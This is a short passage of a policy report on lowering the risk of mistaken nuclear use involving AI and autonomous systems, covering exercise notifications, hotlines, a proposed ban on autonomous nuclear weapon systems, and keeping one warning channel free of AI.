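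The European Leadership Network proposes extending advance notice of military exercises to those with autonomous systems, so that a rival is less likely to mistake a drone swarm for the start of an attack. It also recommends testing hotlines regularly and adding procedures for AI incidents. Su and colleagues think a dedicated hotline could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan, whose leaders would have very little time to clear up a mistake. The hotline's value would depend on whether each side believed what the other said.

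Su and colleagues also propose banning autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They note that the ban might have to cover vehicles that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, because a state could otherwise claim that a nuclear system was conventional. A ban on putting nuclear warheads on any drone or uncrewed submarine might be easier to check, since inspectors could look for warheads instead of trying to understand the software.

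The European Leadership Network (2026) points out that a state can strengthen its protections against mistaken nuclear use without negotiation, a treaty or verification. For example, a government that keeps one warning channel free of AI lowers its risk of launching by mistake, even if its rivals do not believe it has.
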